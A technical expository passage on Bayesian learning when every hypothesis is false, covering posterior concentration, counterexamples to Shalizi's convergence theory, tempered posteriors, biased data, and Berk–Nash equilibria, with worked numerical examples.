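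Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, also correct it. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for this class, but did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. It also wrongly said that all players must know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct that class of strategies and prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach $\varepsilon$-Nash play in any known, computable repeated game.

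If the players don't know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough for convergence. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players of matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two rounds in three, while the other always shows heads and wins the remaining third. The second player could do better by changing its play, but it never does, because its prior gives high probability to losing all future reward if it deviates. Both papers obtain convergence with Thompson sampling instead. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore enough for its policy to become an $\varepsilon$-best response to the other players with probability approaching 1. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's agents, these agents are not Bayes-optimal.

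Leike and colleagues prove that no reflective oracle is computable, though some are limit-computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions and assigns rough answers to the first few. It checks those answers for consistency by running the programs for a limited number of steps, then adds more questions and more precision. If the answers can't be extended consistently, it goes back and revises them. Each answer changes only finitely many times, but there is no way to know whether the current one is final. An agent could therefore run the procedure indefinitely without knowing whether it had a grain of truth yet.

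The proofs also assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle, although more than one exists. Wyeth and colleagues admit it is hard to see what could justify this assumption for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to agents that are uncertain about themselves. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including its own behaviour, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its choices can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two identical copies playing a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice it does. With a grain of truth, these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly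 optimal by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about the consequences of actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth, so the difficulty of computing those oracles applies here too.

Kusum uses the same methods to slightly relax the realizability assumption. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits come from a source that no program can describe. Then no hypothesis in the class is true of the whole sequence. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed earlier that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this simple rule, although a normalized version, in which the probabilities sum to one, does learn it.

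With a reflective oracle, programs can consult the oracle about the learner, so the learner's class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the learner's own predictions on odd bits. The bounded-loss inequality therefore applies to this hypothesis. The learner and the hypothesis have equal log loss on the odd bits, and the hypothesis has zero loss on the even bits, so the learner's total log loss on the even bits is at most the length of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. The learner therefore comes to predict the even bits correctly, with no assumption about how the odd bits are generated.

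## Proofs for a learner whose hypotheses are all false

If every hypothesis in the class is false, the bounded-loss inequality still holds, but it only compares the learner with its own hypotheses, which may all predict poorly. The data source and the prior both affect which false hypothesis the learner ends up believing and how well it then predicts.

### Independent data

The statistician Robert Berk gave an early answer in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent data, this set consists of the hypotheses that best approximate the truth.

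Suppose the earlier learner, which considers only the heads-leaning and tails-leaning coins, sees flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 flips, it has typically seen about 20 more heads than tails. Each surplus head triples the odds in favour of the heads-leaning coin, so they reach around 3.5 billion to one. The learner is now practically certain of a false hypothesis, though it is the closer of the two to the truth.

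If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong. The logarithm of the odds then follows a random walk with no drift, which with probability 1 passes every level in both directions infinitely often. The learner therefore keeps switching between being nearly certain of one coin and nearly certain of the other. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles within the carrier. When the model is correct, the carrier is the single true value, and the posterior converges to it.

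Learning can also go wrong when two false hypotheses fit the data almost equally well, because convergence is slow. *Incorrect Models*, a lecture on the computational economics site QuantEcon, simulates a worker who believes that all wages come from a single distribution, which is one of two possibilities. In fact, each wage comes from one of the two at random. The worker eventually becomes certain of the first distribution if it supplies more than about 31.2% of wages, and of the second if the first supplies less. But in simulations with 5,000 wage draws, the worker still favoured the first at 29.3% and the second at 31.3%.

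Berk's results required strong restrictions on the hypotheses. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended his results to infinite-dimensional classes and gave rates of convergence. These rates depend on how large the class is and how much prior probability lies near the best approximations. The results still require independent data.

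### Dependent data

Shalizi replaced independence with a much weaker assumption. His argument starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability a hypothesis gave to the data divided by the probability the truth gave to them. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per step, so dividing it by the number of steps gives an average over time. Shalizi assumes that for each hypothesis $\nu$ this average converges, with probability 1, to minus the KL divergence rate:

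$$\frac{1}{t}\log_2\frac{\nu(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_t)}\ \to\ -r(\nu)$$

On the alternating coin, for example, the rate for a fixed bias of 1/2 is about 0.21 bits per flip lower than the rate for a fixed bias of 3/4. A learner who starts with even odds between them therefore favours 1/2 by about 1.8 million to one after 100 flips.

The next step concerns the mixture $\xi$. Since $\xi$ is at least $w_0(\nu')\,\nu'$ for any hypothesis $\nu'$, the ratio $\xi/P$ can't shrink at a faster exponential rate than $\nu'/P$ does. Write $r^*$ for the lowest rate in the class, or for the limit that the rates approach if there is no lowest. Then $\xi/P$ shrinks no faster than about $2^{-r^*t}$. The posterior of $\nu$ is $w_0(\nu)\,\nu/\xi$, so

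$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log_2 w_t(\nu)\ \le\ -\big(r(\nu)-r^*\big)$$

If a hypothesis's rate is 0.1 bits per step above the best, its posterior probability therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000 every 100 steps. Under further assumptions, Shalizi proves that $r(\nu)-r^*$ is the exact rate of decay. He compares the process to natural selection, with hypotheses as competing types in a population and likelihood as their fitness.

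The same reasoning shows that, in the long run, the learner's average extra log loss per step, compared with a forecaster who knows the truth, is at most $r^*$. Shalizi makes the stronger claim that the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the learner's forecast is from the true probabilities, eventually stays at or below $r^*$ at every step.

This stronger statement can fail. Suppose a source produces fair coin flips, except that a 0 always follows ten 1s in a row, and the learner's only hypothesis is a fair coin. The forced 0 comes once in 2,047 flips on average, and the learner loses one extra bit each time, so $r^*$ is about 0.0005 bits. But after ten 1s in a row, the learner gives probability 1/2 to a 0 that is certain, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.59. The bound does hold for the average over time, which allows bad forecasts in rare situations.

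### Where ergodicity comes in

Shalizi needs ergodicity, or something like it, to ensure that the average in the first formula converges. The law of large numbers ensures this for independent data, and the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem of information theory does so for data from a stationary ergodic source. A generalized version of that theorem covers hypotheses that are Markov chains of finite order. Shalizi remarks that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if the past performance of the likelihood were no guide to the future.

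When a source is stationary but not ergodic, the average still converges, to a limit that depends on which ergodic component the run comes from. Shalizi's results then apply separately to each component.

In the two-coin process, for example, suppose the learner considers only fixed biases of 3/4 and 1/2. Over many runs, a bias of 3/4 averages about 0.40 extra bits per flip (none in half the runs and 0.79 in the rest), whereas a bias of 1/2 adds 0.19 in every run. By this measure 1/2 is the better approximation, but the learner becomes certain of 3/4 in the half of the runs that use the heads-leaning coin.

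### Why the prior has to suit the source

A hypothesis class can be so flexible that some hypothesis always fits the data so far. Shalizi considers hypotheses that each predict the endless repetition of one finite string. After any $t$ steps, one of these hypotheses gave the observed data probability 1. Later observations soon refute that hypothesis, but by then a longer string fits. The prior has to give such hypotheses very little weight to stop them from dominating the posterior forever.

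Shalizi works out how small a prior probability is small enough for a set of hypotheses to become negligible. Under the true distribution, the expected likelihood ratio of any hypothesis is at most 1. So if a set has prior probability $2^{-\beta t}$, its expected contribution to $\xi/P$ is at most $2^{-\beta t}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the contribution exceeds $2^{-\beta t/2}$ is at most $2^{-\beta t/2}$. These chances have a finite sum over all $t$, so with probability 1 the contribution exceeds $2^{-\beta t/2}$ only finitely often. Since $\xi/P$ itself shrinks no faster than about $2^{-r^*t}$, the set becomes negligible if $\beta>2r^*$.

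Shalizi therefore requires the prior probability of hypotheses whose averages are still far from their limits at time $t$ to fall at such a rate. The required rate depends on $r^*$, which measures how wrong the best hypothesis is, and the learner doesn't know $r^*$. A prior that meets the condition for one source can fail it for another, so nobody can check the condition from the prior alone. Another of his conditions limits how long the total likelihood of the better-behaved hypotheses can stay far from its limit. Shalizi calls this condition "frankly annoying", because it is hard to verify and he chose it to fill a gap in a proof.

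These conditions are not enough. Mildner (2026) concluded in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* that Shalizi's theory is incorrect, and constructed a counterexample to its theorem on rates of convergence. The problem also affects Shalizi's more basic claim that the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses goes to zero if their rates all exceed $r^*$ by some fixed amount.

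To see why, let the data be fair coin flips. A "steady" hypothesis has prior probability 1/2 and always gives heads a probability of 3/4, for an expected excess loss of 0.21 bits per flip. The other hypotheses are numbered $k=2,3,4,\dots$ and have prior probabilities $2^{-k}$. Hypothesis $k$ matches the steady one except from the last $20k$ flips before flip $10^k$ onwards. It gives heads the correct probability of 1/2 for those $20k$ flips, then 9/10 from flip $10^k$ on, for an expected excess loss of 0.74 bits per flip.

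During its good stretch, hypothesis $k$ gains about $4.15k$ bits on the steady hypothesis, which is more than the $k-1$ bits it was behind at the start. So for every large $k$, the learner is almost certain of hypothesis $k$ at flip $10^k$, just as it starts predicting badly. Hypothesis $k$ loses its lead within about $6k$ flips, but another hypothesis takes over around flip $10^{k+1}$.

The posterior probability of each numbered hypothesis tends to zero, as the formula for single hypotheses requires, but their combined posterior probability returns to nearly 1 infinitely often. This example satisfies every condition of Shalizi's convergence theorem. His condition on total likelihood controls the whole class, but his proof also uses it for smaller sets within the class, where it can fail. Even so, the learner's total log loss never exceeds that of the steady hypothesis by more than one bit.

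None of this can happen in a finite class, where the formula for single hypotheses is enough to show that all the probability goes to the best approximations. For infinite classes, Mildner gives new proofs of convergence, with rates, that cover dependent data, false hypotheses and classes with no best member. The proofs require the average log-likelihood ratio to converge in expectation for each hypothesis and, again, the prior probability outside certain well-behaved sets to shrink exponentially.

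### Good predictions without settled beliefs

Shalizi's main example is the "even process", a source of 0s and 1s in which every complete block of 1s has even length. It has two hidden states. In the first, it produces a 0 and stays there, or produces a 1 and moves to the second, each with probability 1/2. In the second, it always produces a 1 and returns to the first. The process is stationary and ergodic.

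The learner's hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order $k$, which predict the next symbol from the last $k$ symbols and give every symbol a positive probability. All of them are false, because the next symbol can depend on whether the current block of 1s has odd or even length, and the last $k$ symbols don't show this when they are all 1s. A longer window helps because it is less often all 1s. The lowest extra loss that chains can approach is about 0.21 bits per symbol for $k = 1$, 0.13 for $k = 2$ and 0.10 for $k = 3$. It tends to zero as $k$ grows but is positive for every finite $k$.

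So $r^*=0$, but no hypothesis attains it. Every fixed chain is eventually worse than some longer one, and the learner abandons them all in turn. Its average extra log loss still goes to zero. (Shalizi claims the forecasts converge at every step, but the sound version of his bound only gives convergence on average. The learner could still predict badly when a block of 1s runs longer than any before it.)

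The learner also never learns some simple facts about the source. The true source never produces 010, since that would contain a block of just one 1. Every chain in the class gives 010 a positive probability, so the learner does too, however much data it sees.

A mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any of its members. With squared error, the mixture's loss equals the average loss of the individual hypotheses minus the variance of their predictions. If the coin is fair and the learner gives equal weight to biases of 3/4 and 1/4, it assigns heads the correct probability of 1/2, though both hypotheses are wrong. Shalizi suggests that it may therefore help for the posterior to stay spread over several hypotheses that make different mistakes.

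### A guarantee for every sequence of data

Some results need no assumption about the source at all. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, consider a learner who assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution over finitely many outcomes. Let $f_t$ be the frequencies of the outcomes observed so far, and let $M_\varepsilon(f_t)$ be the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from those frequencies is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest available. Then for any $\alpha<1$ there is a constant $A(\varepsilon)>0$ such that

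$$\frac{w_t\big(M_\varepsilon(f_t)\big)}{1-w_t\big(M_\varepsilon(f_t)\big)}\ \ge\ A(\varepsilon)\,e^{\alpha\varepsilon t}$$

at every step, on every sequence to which at least one hypothesis gives positive probability. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.9$ and 1,000 observations, the exponential factor is about 8,100. (The divergence here uses natural logarithms.)

Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar result in 1990 for priors that cover every possible distribution. Fudenberg and colleagues allow the prior to leave some out, provided that, for each size of neighbourhood, it gives at least a fixed positive probability to the neighbourhood of every distribution it covers. Their result holds for every sequence of data, so it applies even when the learner's own actions have shaped the data. For independent data, it also adds an exponential rate of convergence to Berk's theorem. They extend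 the result to a learner who assumes the data come from a Markov chain, if all the hypotheses agree on which transitions are possible.

The posterior concentrates on the nearly best hypotheses, not necessarily on the single best one. Suppose a learner's two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the coin alternates, starting with heads. After any odd number of flips, 3/4 fits the frequencies slightly better, but the odds in its favor are only three to one, however long the record. Both hypotheses are nearly best, so the posterior doesn't settle on either.

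This guarantee concerns how well the learner's beliefs fit the past. Without ergodicity or a similar condition, past frequencies may provide no information about the next observation.

### The doubling runs in full

These guarantees can hold even when the learner's predictions aren't useful. One example is the sequence of one head, two tails, four heads and so on, where each run is twice as long as the last. A learner who assumes independent flips with a fixed, unknown bias satisfies the theorem's conditions for every sequence, so its beliefs follow the share of heads.

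After 2,047 flips, the learner's posterior for the bias is centred on 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The next 2,048 flips are all tails, and they move the centre to 1/3, more than 30 of those standard deviations away. The posterior narrows with every run, so the learner becomes more certain even though its estimate swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

The learner's log loss looks much better. The first ten runs contain 341 heads in 1,023 flips, and the learner's total loss on them is about 944 bits. The best fixed bias in hindsight, 1/3, has a loss of 939 bits. The difference is less than 5 bits, within the 10-bit bound for Laplace's rule. At the ends of later runs, the average loss of both is close to 0.918 bits per flip. It rises to 1 bit a third of the way into each run, when heads and tails have been equally frequent so far, and then falls back.

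But a forecaster who expects the last outcome to repeat is wrong only when the outcome switches, which happens nine times in these 1,023 flips. The learner favours the wrong side on 341 flips, because it spends the first third of each run expecting the previous run's outcome. If the forecaster who expects repeats gives them a probability of 99%, its total log loss is about 75 bits. The learner does not predict much worse than any hypothesis in its class, but all of those hypotheses predict this sequence badly.

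A broader class would help, even if it still contained no true hypothesis. Suppose the learner also gave a prior of 1/1000 to the rule that the last outcome repeats 99% of the time. This rule is false because it doesn't describe when the runs end, but its loss is far lower, and the learner's loss would exceed it by at most 10 bits.

### What else can go wrong

MIRI lists several things besides settled beliefs that a learner can lose without realizability. One is calibration, which means that events the learner calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the doubling sequence, among the flips where the learner gave heads a probability close to 1/2, the share that landed heads also swings between about 2/3 after a run of heads and about 1/3 after a run of tails.

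Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, even with independent data and a posterior that converges. Suppose each round of a lottery shows a fair coin flip and, independently, pays a million dollars with probability 1/1000. The learner has two hypotheses. The first describes the coin correctly but puts the chance of the prize at one in a million. The second describes the prize correctly but says the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Compared with the true distribution, the first has an expected log loss about 0.009 bits higher per round, and the second about 0.029 bits higher. Log loss depends on the probability a hypothesis gave to the outcome, regardless of how much money the outcome paid, so the learner becomes certain of the first hypothesis. It then expects an average payout of one dollar per round, but the true average is a thousand dollars.

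Latent variables, which affect the data but don't appear in it, are another difficulty. In the even process, the hidden state records whether the current block of 1s has odd or even length so far. The learner can predict well on average, but it never identifies this state because none of its chains contains such a variable.

A learner can get causal structure wrong in the same way. Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of rain. A learner might consider only two hypotheses, that the reading causes rain or that rain causes the reading. Either one can match exactly how often the two occur together. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the first hypothesis wrongly predicts a change in the chance of rain.

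MIRI describes a related problem with beliefs about mathematics. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior over mathematical statements contains no correct hypothesis. As a learner updates such a prior on more and more theorems, its beliefs can oscillate wildly.

### Inconsistency with independent data

The posterior can fail to find the best approximation even when the data are independent, which is as well behaved as an ergodic source can be. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using simulations of an ordinary statistical task, fitting a curve to noisy points.

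In their simplest experiment, a fair coin flip determines how each point is generated. On heads, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $y$ is random noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner's hypotheses are polynomials of various degrees, each of which assumes the same amount of noise at every $x$. Only this assumption is false. The best approximation is the flat line $y=0$, which belongs to the simplest model and has substantial prior probability. The points at (0, 0) lie on this line, so they ought to make the task easier.

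Instead, the learner overfits. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, its average curve follows the noise, and its predictions have a large squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen obtained essentially the same results when they replaced the polynomials with many independent inputs, and the posterior shifted to more and more complex models as data accumulated. When the learner used one large but finite model, it recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct. It did very well when it trained only on the noisy points, for which its assumption holds.

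Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between a mixture and its members. The flat line has to use one noise level everywhere, so it expects too much noise at $x=0$ and too little elsewhere. A mixture of many wiggly curves that nearly agree at $x=0$ and spread out elsewhere is narrow where the data are exact and broad where they are noisy. It can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, an effect they call hypercompression. This leads the learner to favor wiggly curves, even though the curves themselves predict $y$ badly.

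The same thing happens with the numbered hypotheses in the earlier coin example. When even the best hypothesis loses something at every step, another can overtake it for a while, which could not happen if the best hypothesis were true.

This evidence comes from simulations, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that inconsistency is possible in a more artificial classification problem. The simulations don't contradict theorems like Kleijn and van der Vaart's, which need stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur with real-world data, and that standard Bayesian updating is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

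### Tempered posteriors

Their repair is to update more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$w_t^{(\eta)}(\nu)\ \propto\ w_0(\nu)\,\nu(x_1,\dots,x_t)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives Bayes' rule, and $\eta=0$ leaves the prior unchanged. With $\eta=1/2$, a head multiplies the odds of the 3/4 coin against the 1/4 coin by $\sqrt3$ instead of 3. Tempering doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest KL divergence rate, but the learner needs more evidence for a hypothesis before believing it.

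How much tempering a learner needs depends on the problem. In the example with numbered hypotheses, $\eta=1/2$ halves each hypothesis's gain to about $2.1k$ bits, which is still enough to overcome the prior. With $\eta=1/10$, the gain is only about $0.4k$ bits and the takeovers eventually stop. If the good stretches were ten times longer, $\eta=1/10$ would fail too.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It scores each value of $\eta$ by the average log loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by how strongly the learner believes each one, instead of the log loss of their mixture. A value of $\eta$ therefore can't score well just because bad hypotheses predict well when mixed. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their experiments, it clearly outperformed standard Bayes when the model was wrong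 and was hardly worse when the model was right. Learning $\eta$ by Bayes' rule didn't work, because it left $\eta$ too high.

Tempering is now a standard tool, but there is no standard way to choose the learning rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that the available methods pursue different goals. One goal is accurate error bars, since under misspecification a posterior's intervals contain the best-fitting value less often than they should. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that a single learning rate can't in general correct the intervals for all parameters at once.

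A natural way to choose $\eta$ is to check whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one recently proposed check of this kind can't distinguish between learning rates in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise. It also cites a result that tempering can leave predictions unchanged in large samples.

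*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes an earlier proof that tempered posteriors are robust if the probability of misspecification vanishes as the data accumulate. That proof doesn't cover a learner whose hypotheses are permanently false. Mildner's convergence theorems cover this case for both tempered posteriors and Bayes' rule, under the same kind of conditions on the prior and the source.

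Tempering does not stop the estimate from oscillating on the doubling runs. With a uniform prior, the tempered estimate of the bias after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(\eta h+1)/(\eta n+2)$. For any fixed $\eta > 0$, this approaches the observed share of heads as $n$ grows, so it also swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

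## Models of outside influences that bias the data

If an outside influence affects a learner's data and none of the learner's hypotheses represents it, the learner attributes the effect to some other factor, which biases its estimate of that factor. The harm depends mainly on whether the influence stays constant over time and whether it responds to the learner's actions.

### Overwritten outcomes

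Suppose a machine succeeds at a task 60% of the time, but a faulty recorder overwrites a random 10% of all outcomes as failures. The recorded success rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A learner who assumes independent trials with a fixed success rate, and has no hypothesis about the recorder, will have a posterior centred near 0.54. After 10,000 trials the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.005, so the machine's true rate is 12 standard deviations away. This gap grows with more data, from about 1.2 standard deviations after 100 trials to 120 after a million.

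The learner's forecasts of the records are nonetheless as good as they can be. The records are independent with a fixed rate of 0.54, so one hypothesis in the class describes them exactly, and the theorems for realizable priors apply. The learner's mistake is treating the rate in the records as the machine's own rate. No test against the records can reveal this mistake, because the model fits them perfectly.

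Adding the fault to the hypothesis class only partly solves the problem. If the machine's rate is $r$ and the recorder overwrites a fraction $c$ of outcomes, the records only determine the product $r(1-c)$. A learner who believes that $c$ is between 0 and 20% can conclude that $r$ is between 0.54 and 0.675, but more records won't narrow that range. The learner then has to allow for the whole range, or plan for the worst value in it, unless it gets evidence from outside the records. For example, someone could check 400 of the recorded failures by hand. About 13% of recorded failures are really successes, so they would find about 52, which is enough to estimate $r$ to within about 0.01.

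The bias doesn't affect the choice between machines if the recorder lowers all their success rates by the same proportion, because the ranking stays the same. But if the alternative is a machine with an accurately recorded rate of 0.57, the learner prefers it to the better machine and gets 0.03 fewer successes per trial on average.

### Bursts and changes after training

Now suppose the recorder works properly except during 1,000 consecutive trials, all of which it records as failures. After 10,000 trials, the records contain about 5,400 successes, as before. A learner that assumes independent trials uses only the counts, so its posterior is also the same.

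After that the two cases diverge. The burst's effect on the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials, so the estimate reaches 0.594 after 100,000 trials. The posterior's standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error therefore eventually becomes small compared with the posterior's standard deviation, but it takes about 1.5 million trials to fall to one standard deviation.

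A burst is also much easier to detect. At a success rate of 0.54, the learner incurs about 1,120 bits of log loss on a run of 1,000 failures. A hypothesis that the recorder got stuck for exactly those trials would avoid this loss. Even with a prior of one in a million, it would start only 20 bits behind and quickly become the more probable hypothesis.

A change in the recorder after training causes a different problem. Suppose the recorder overwrites 10% of outcomes throughout 10,000 training trials, and then someone repairs it. The learner's estimate starts at 0.54, and if it keeps learning, it takes another 10,000 trials to reach 0.57. If it stops learning when training ends, the estimate stays at 0.54. Its average log loss doesn't reveal the error, because it falls slightly after the repair, from about 0.995 to 0.981 bits per trial. A forecaster who knew the new rate would do only about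 0.01 bits better. If the fault begins only after training, further learning moves the estimate of the machine's rate away from the correct value of 0.6 towards 0.54.

Theorems that assume a stationary ergodic source apply when a steady fault biases the data, but not when the source's statistics change at the end of training, however well the learner has fitted the training data.

### Influences that respond to the agent

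An influence can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes at each step, and a rival blocks route A more often as the agent uses it more. If the agent uses A a fraction $x$ of the time, A succeeds with probability $0.8-0.4x$. Route B succeeds with probability 0.6 regardless of how often the agent uses it.

The agent assumes that each route has a fixed success rate. It tries both routes often enough to keep learning about them, and otherwise takes the one with the higher estimated success rate. If it uses A less than half the time, new trips on A succeed more than 60% of the time, which raises the estimate for A until the agent uses it more. If it uses A more than half the time, the opposite happens. The agent settles at $x=0.5$, where both routes succeed 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 per step.

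The average reward for any mix is

$$x(0.8-0.4x)+(1-x)\,0.6=0.6+0.2x-0.4x^2$$

which is highest at $x=0.25$, where it is 0.625. The agent therefore loses 0.025 per step, or 250 successes in every 10,000 steps. Its data never show this. Both routes succeed exactly as often as it expects, and by its own calculation every mix of the two earns 0.6.

Even if the agent used A a quarter of the time for a while, it would not continue to do so. Route A would succeed on 70% of trips, so the agent would conclude that A is simply the better route and use it more. But each extra trip on A makes the agent's other trips on A less likely to succeed. At $x=0.25$, an extra trip on A adds only 0.6 successes overall, the same as a trip on B. The agent needs to know this marginal return, but it learns the average return on A instead.

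### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general definition of resting points like $x=0.5$. Write $\sigma(a)$ for the fraction of the time the agent takes action $a$. Let $Q_\sigma(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, which may depend on $\sigma$, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ be the distribution that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. The strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimize

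$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(Q_\sigma(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The condition on beliefs comes from applying Berk's theorem to data that the strategy generates. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, beliefs must be correct.

In the route example, if the agent uses both routes, the best-fitting hypothesis gives A a rate of $0.8-0.4x$ and B a rate of 0.6. Using both is optimal only if these rates are equal, so $x=0.5$. At this value of $x$, $K$ is zero even though the hypothesis is false. Esponda and Pouzo would call the agent's model correctly specified given this strategy, but misspecified overall. A learner can therefore have no excess log loss and still have regret that grows in proportion to time.

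$K$ weights the divergence for each action by how often the agent takes it, so actions the agent never takes don't affect $K$. "Always take B" is therefore also a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent believes that A succeeds less than 60% of the time. So is "always take A", which succeeds only 40% of the time, if the agent believes that B succeeds even less often. The agent in the example avoids these equilibria only because it keeps trying both routes.

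Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. They leave out players who consider how their own actions will change other players' later behaviour, which the route agent would have to do to find $x=0.25$.

A false model doesn't always lead to bad actions. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker chooses how much effort to exert under a progressive tax. Suppose effort $x$ costs $x^2/4$ and produces an average income of $x$, and the tax on an income $z$ is $z^2/4$. The optimal effort is 1. A worker who assumes that the tax is a fixed share of income learns the average tax rate, which is half the marginal rate, and settles at an effort of 4/3. Another worker assumes that the tax is a straight line with an unknown intercept and slope. This model is also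 false, but at equilibrium its slope equals the true marginal rate, so the worker chooses the optimal effort.

An agent can also mistake an outside influence for an effect of its own actions. In one example, an instructor sees a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But when the instructor criticizes every below-average performance, the next one is better by 0.8 standard deviations on average, because a poor performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Performances after praise get worse by the same amount. The instructor has no hypothesis for this regression to the mean, so they attribute the changes to their feedback.

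That belief changes the instructor's behaviour. Suppose the instructor wants good second performances, but incurs a penalty for unfair feedback equal to twice the first performance's distance from average, in standard deviations. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes every performance up to about 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of them, whereas honest feedback would mean criticizing half.

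### Which equilibria can last

An agent's behaviour can converge only to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but not to every such equilibrium. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study an agent with a finite set of actions, each with its own fixed distribution of outcomes. They prove that if the agent settles on one action, that action must be a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Roughly, this means the action is optimal under every best-fitting hypothesis, whereas the basic definition requires it to be optimal under at least one belief over those hypotheses.

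In their example, a monopolist can set a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The most that customers will pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the monopolist believes that it is spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they are equally wrong, and the log odds between them follow a random walk with no drift. The best price is 5 under the higher range and 4 under the lower one. Eventually a run of poor sales makes the monopolist confident of the lower range, and the price drops to 4. Three quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the monopolist goes back to 5. The price never settles, although 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

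The most durable equilibria, which Fudenberg and colleagues call uniformly strict, are those where one action is strictly best under every belief about the best-fitting hypotheses. An agent that starts with beliefs close enough to the best-fitting hypotheses will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, settle permanently on that action. No other kind of equilibrium has this property. The result holds however much the agent values future rewards, so patience alone doesn't protect an agent from settling on a bad action.

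Such an action can be a poor one. In another of their examples, a seller produces 1 or 2 units, and a competitor sees this before choosing its own output. The competitor produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produces 2. Otherwise it produces 1. The seller earns about 1.83 from producing 1 unit and 2.33 from producing 2, but believes that the competitor's output doesn't depend on its own. If it always produces 1 unit, it sees the competitor produce 5/3 units on average and calculates that producing 2 would earn only 1.67, so it stays with 1. It would also stay with 2 units if it always produced 2. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when an agent believes its actions don't affect outcomes, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on any given uniformly strict equilibrium, whatever weights its prior gives the hypotheses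 in its class.

The seller and the route agent make similar mistakes, with opposite results. More use of route A makes A look worse, which pushes the route agent back towards an even split. The seller's high output makes the competitor produce less, which makes high output look even better.

### When beliefs converge

The usual proofs about beliefs, rather than actions, fail when every hypothesis is false. If one hypothesis is true, the expected odds of any other hypothesis against it stay constant, and the proofs use this to show that the odds converge. The earlier learner's hypotheses were that a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4, when the true probability was 0.6. Each head divides the odds in favour of the 1/4 hypothesis by three and each tail multiplies them by three, so the expected odds grow by a factor of 0.6/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4 per flip. Yet the odds themselves go to zero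 with probability 1, and their average grows only because of rare runs with many tails.

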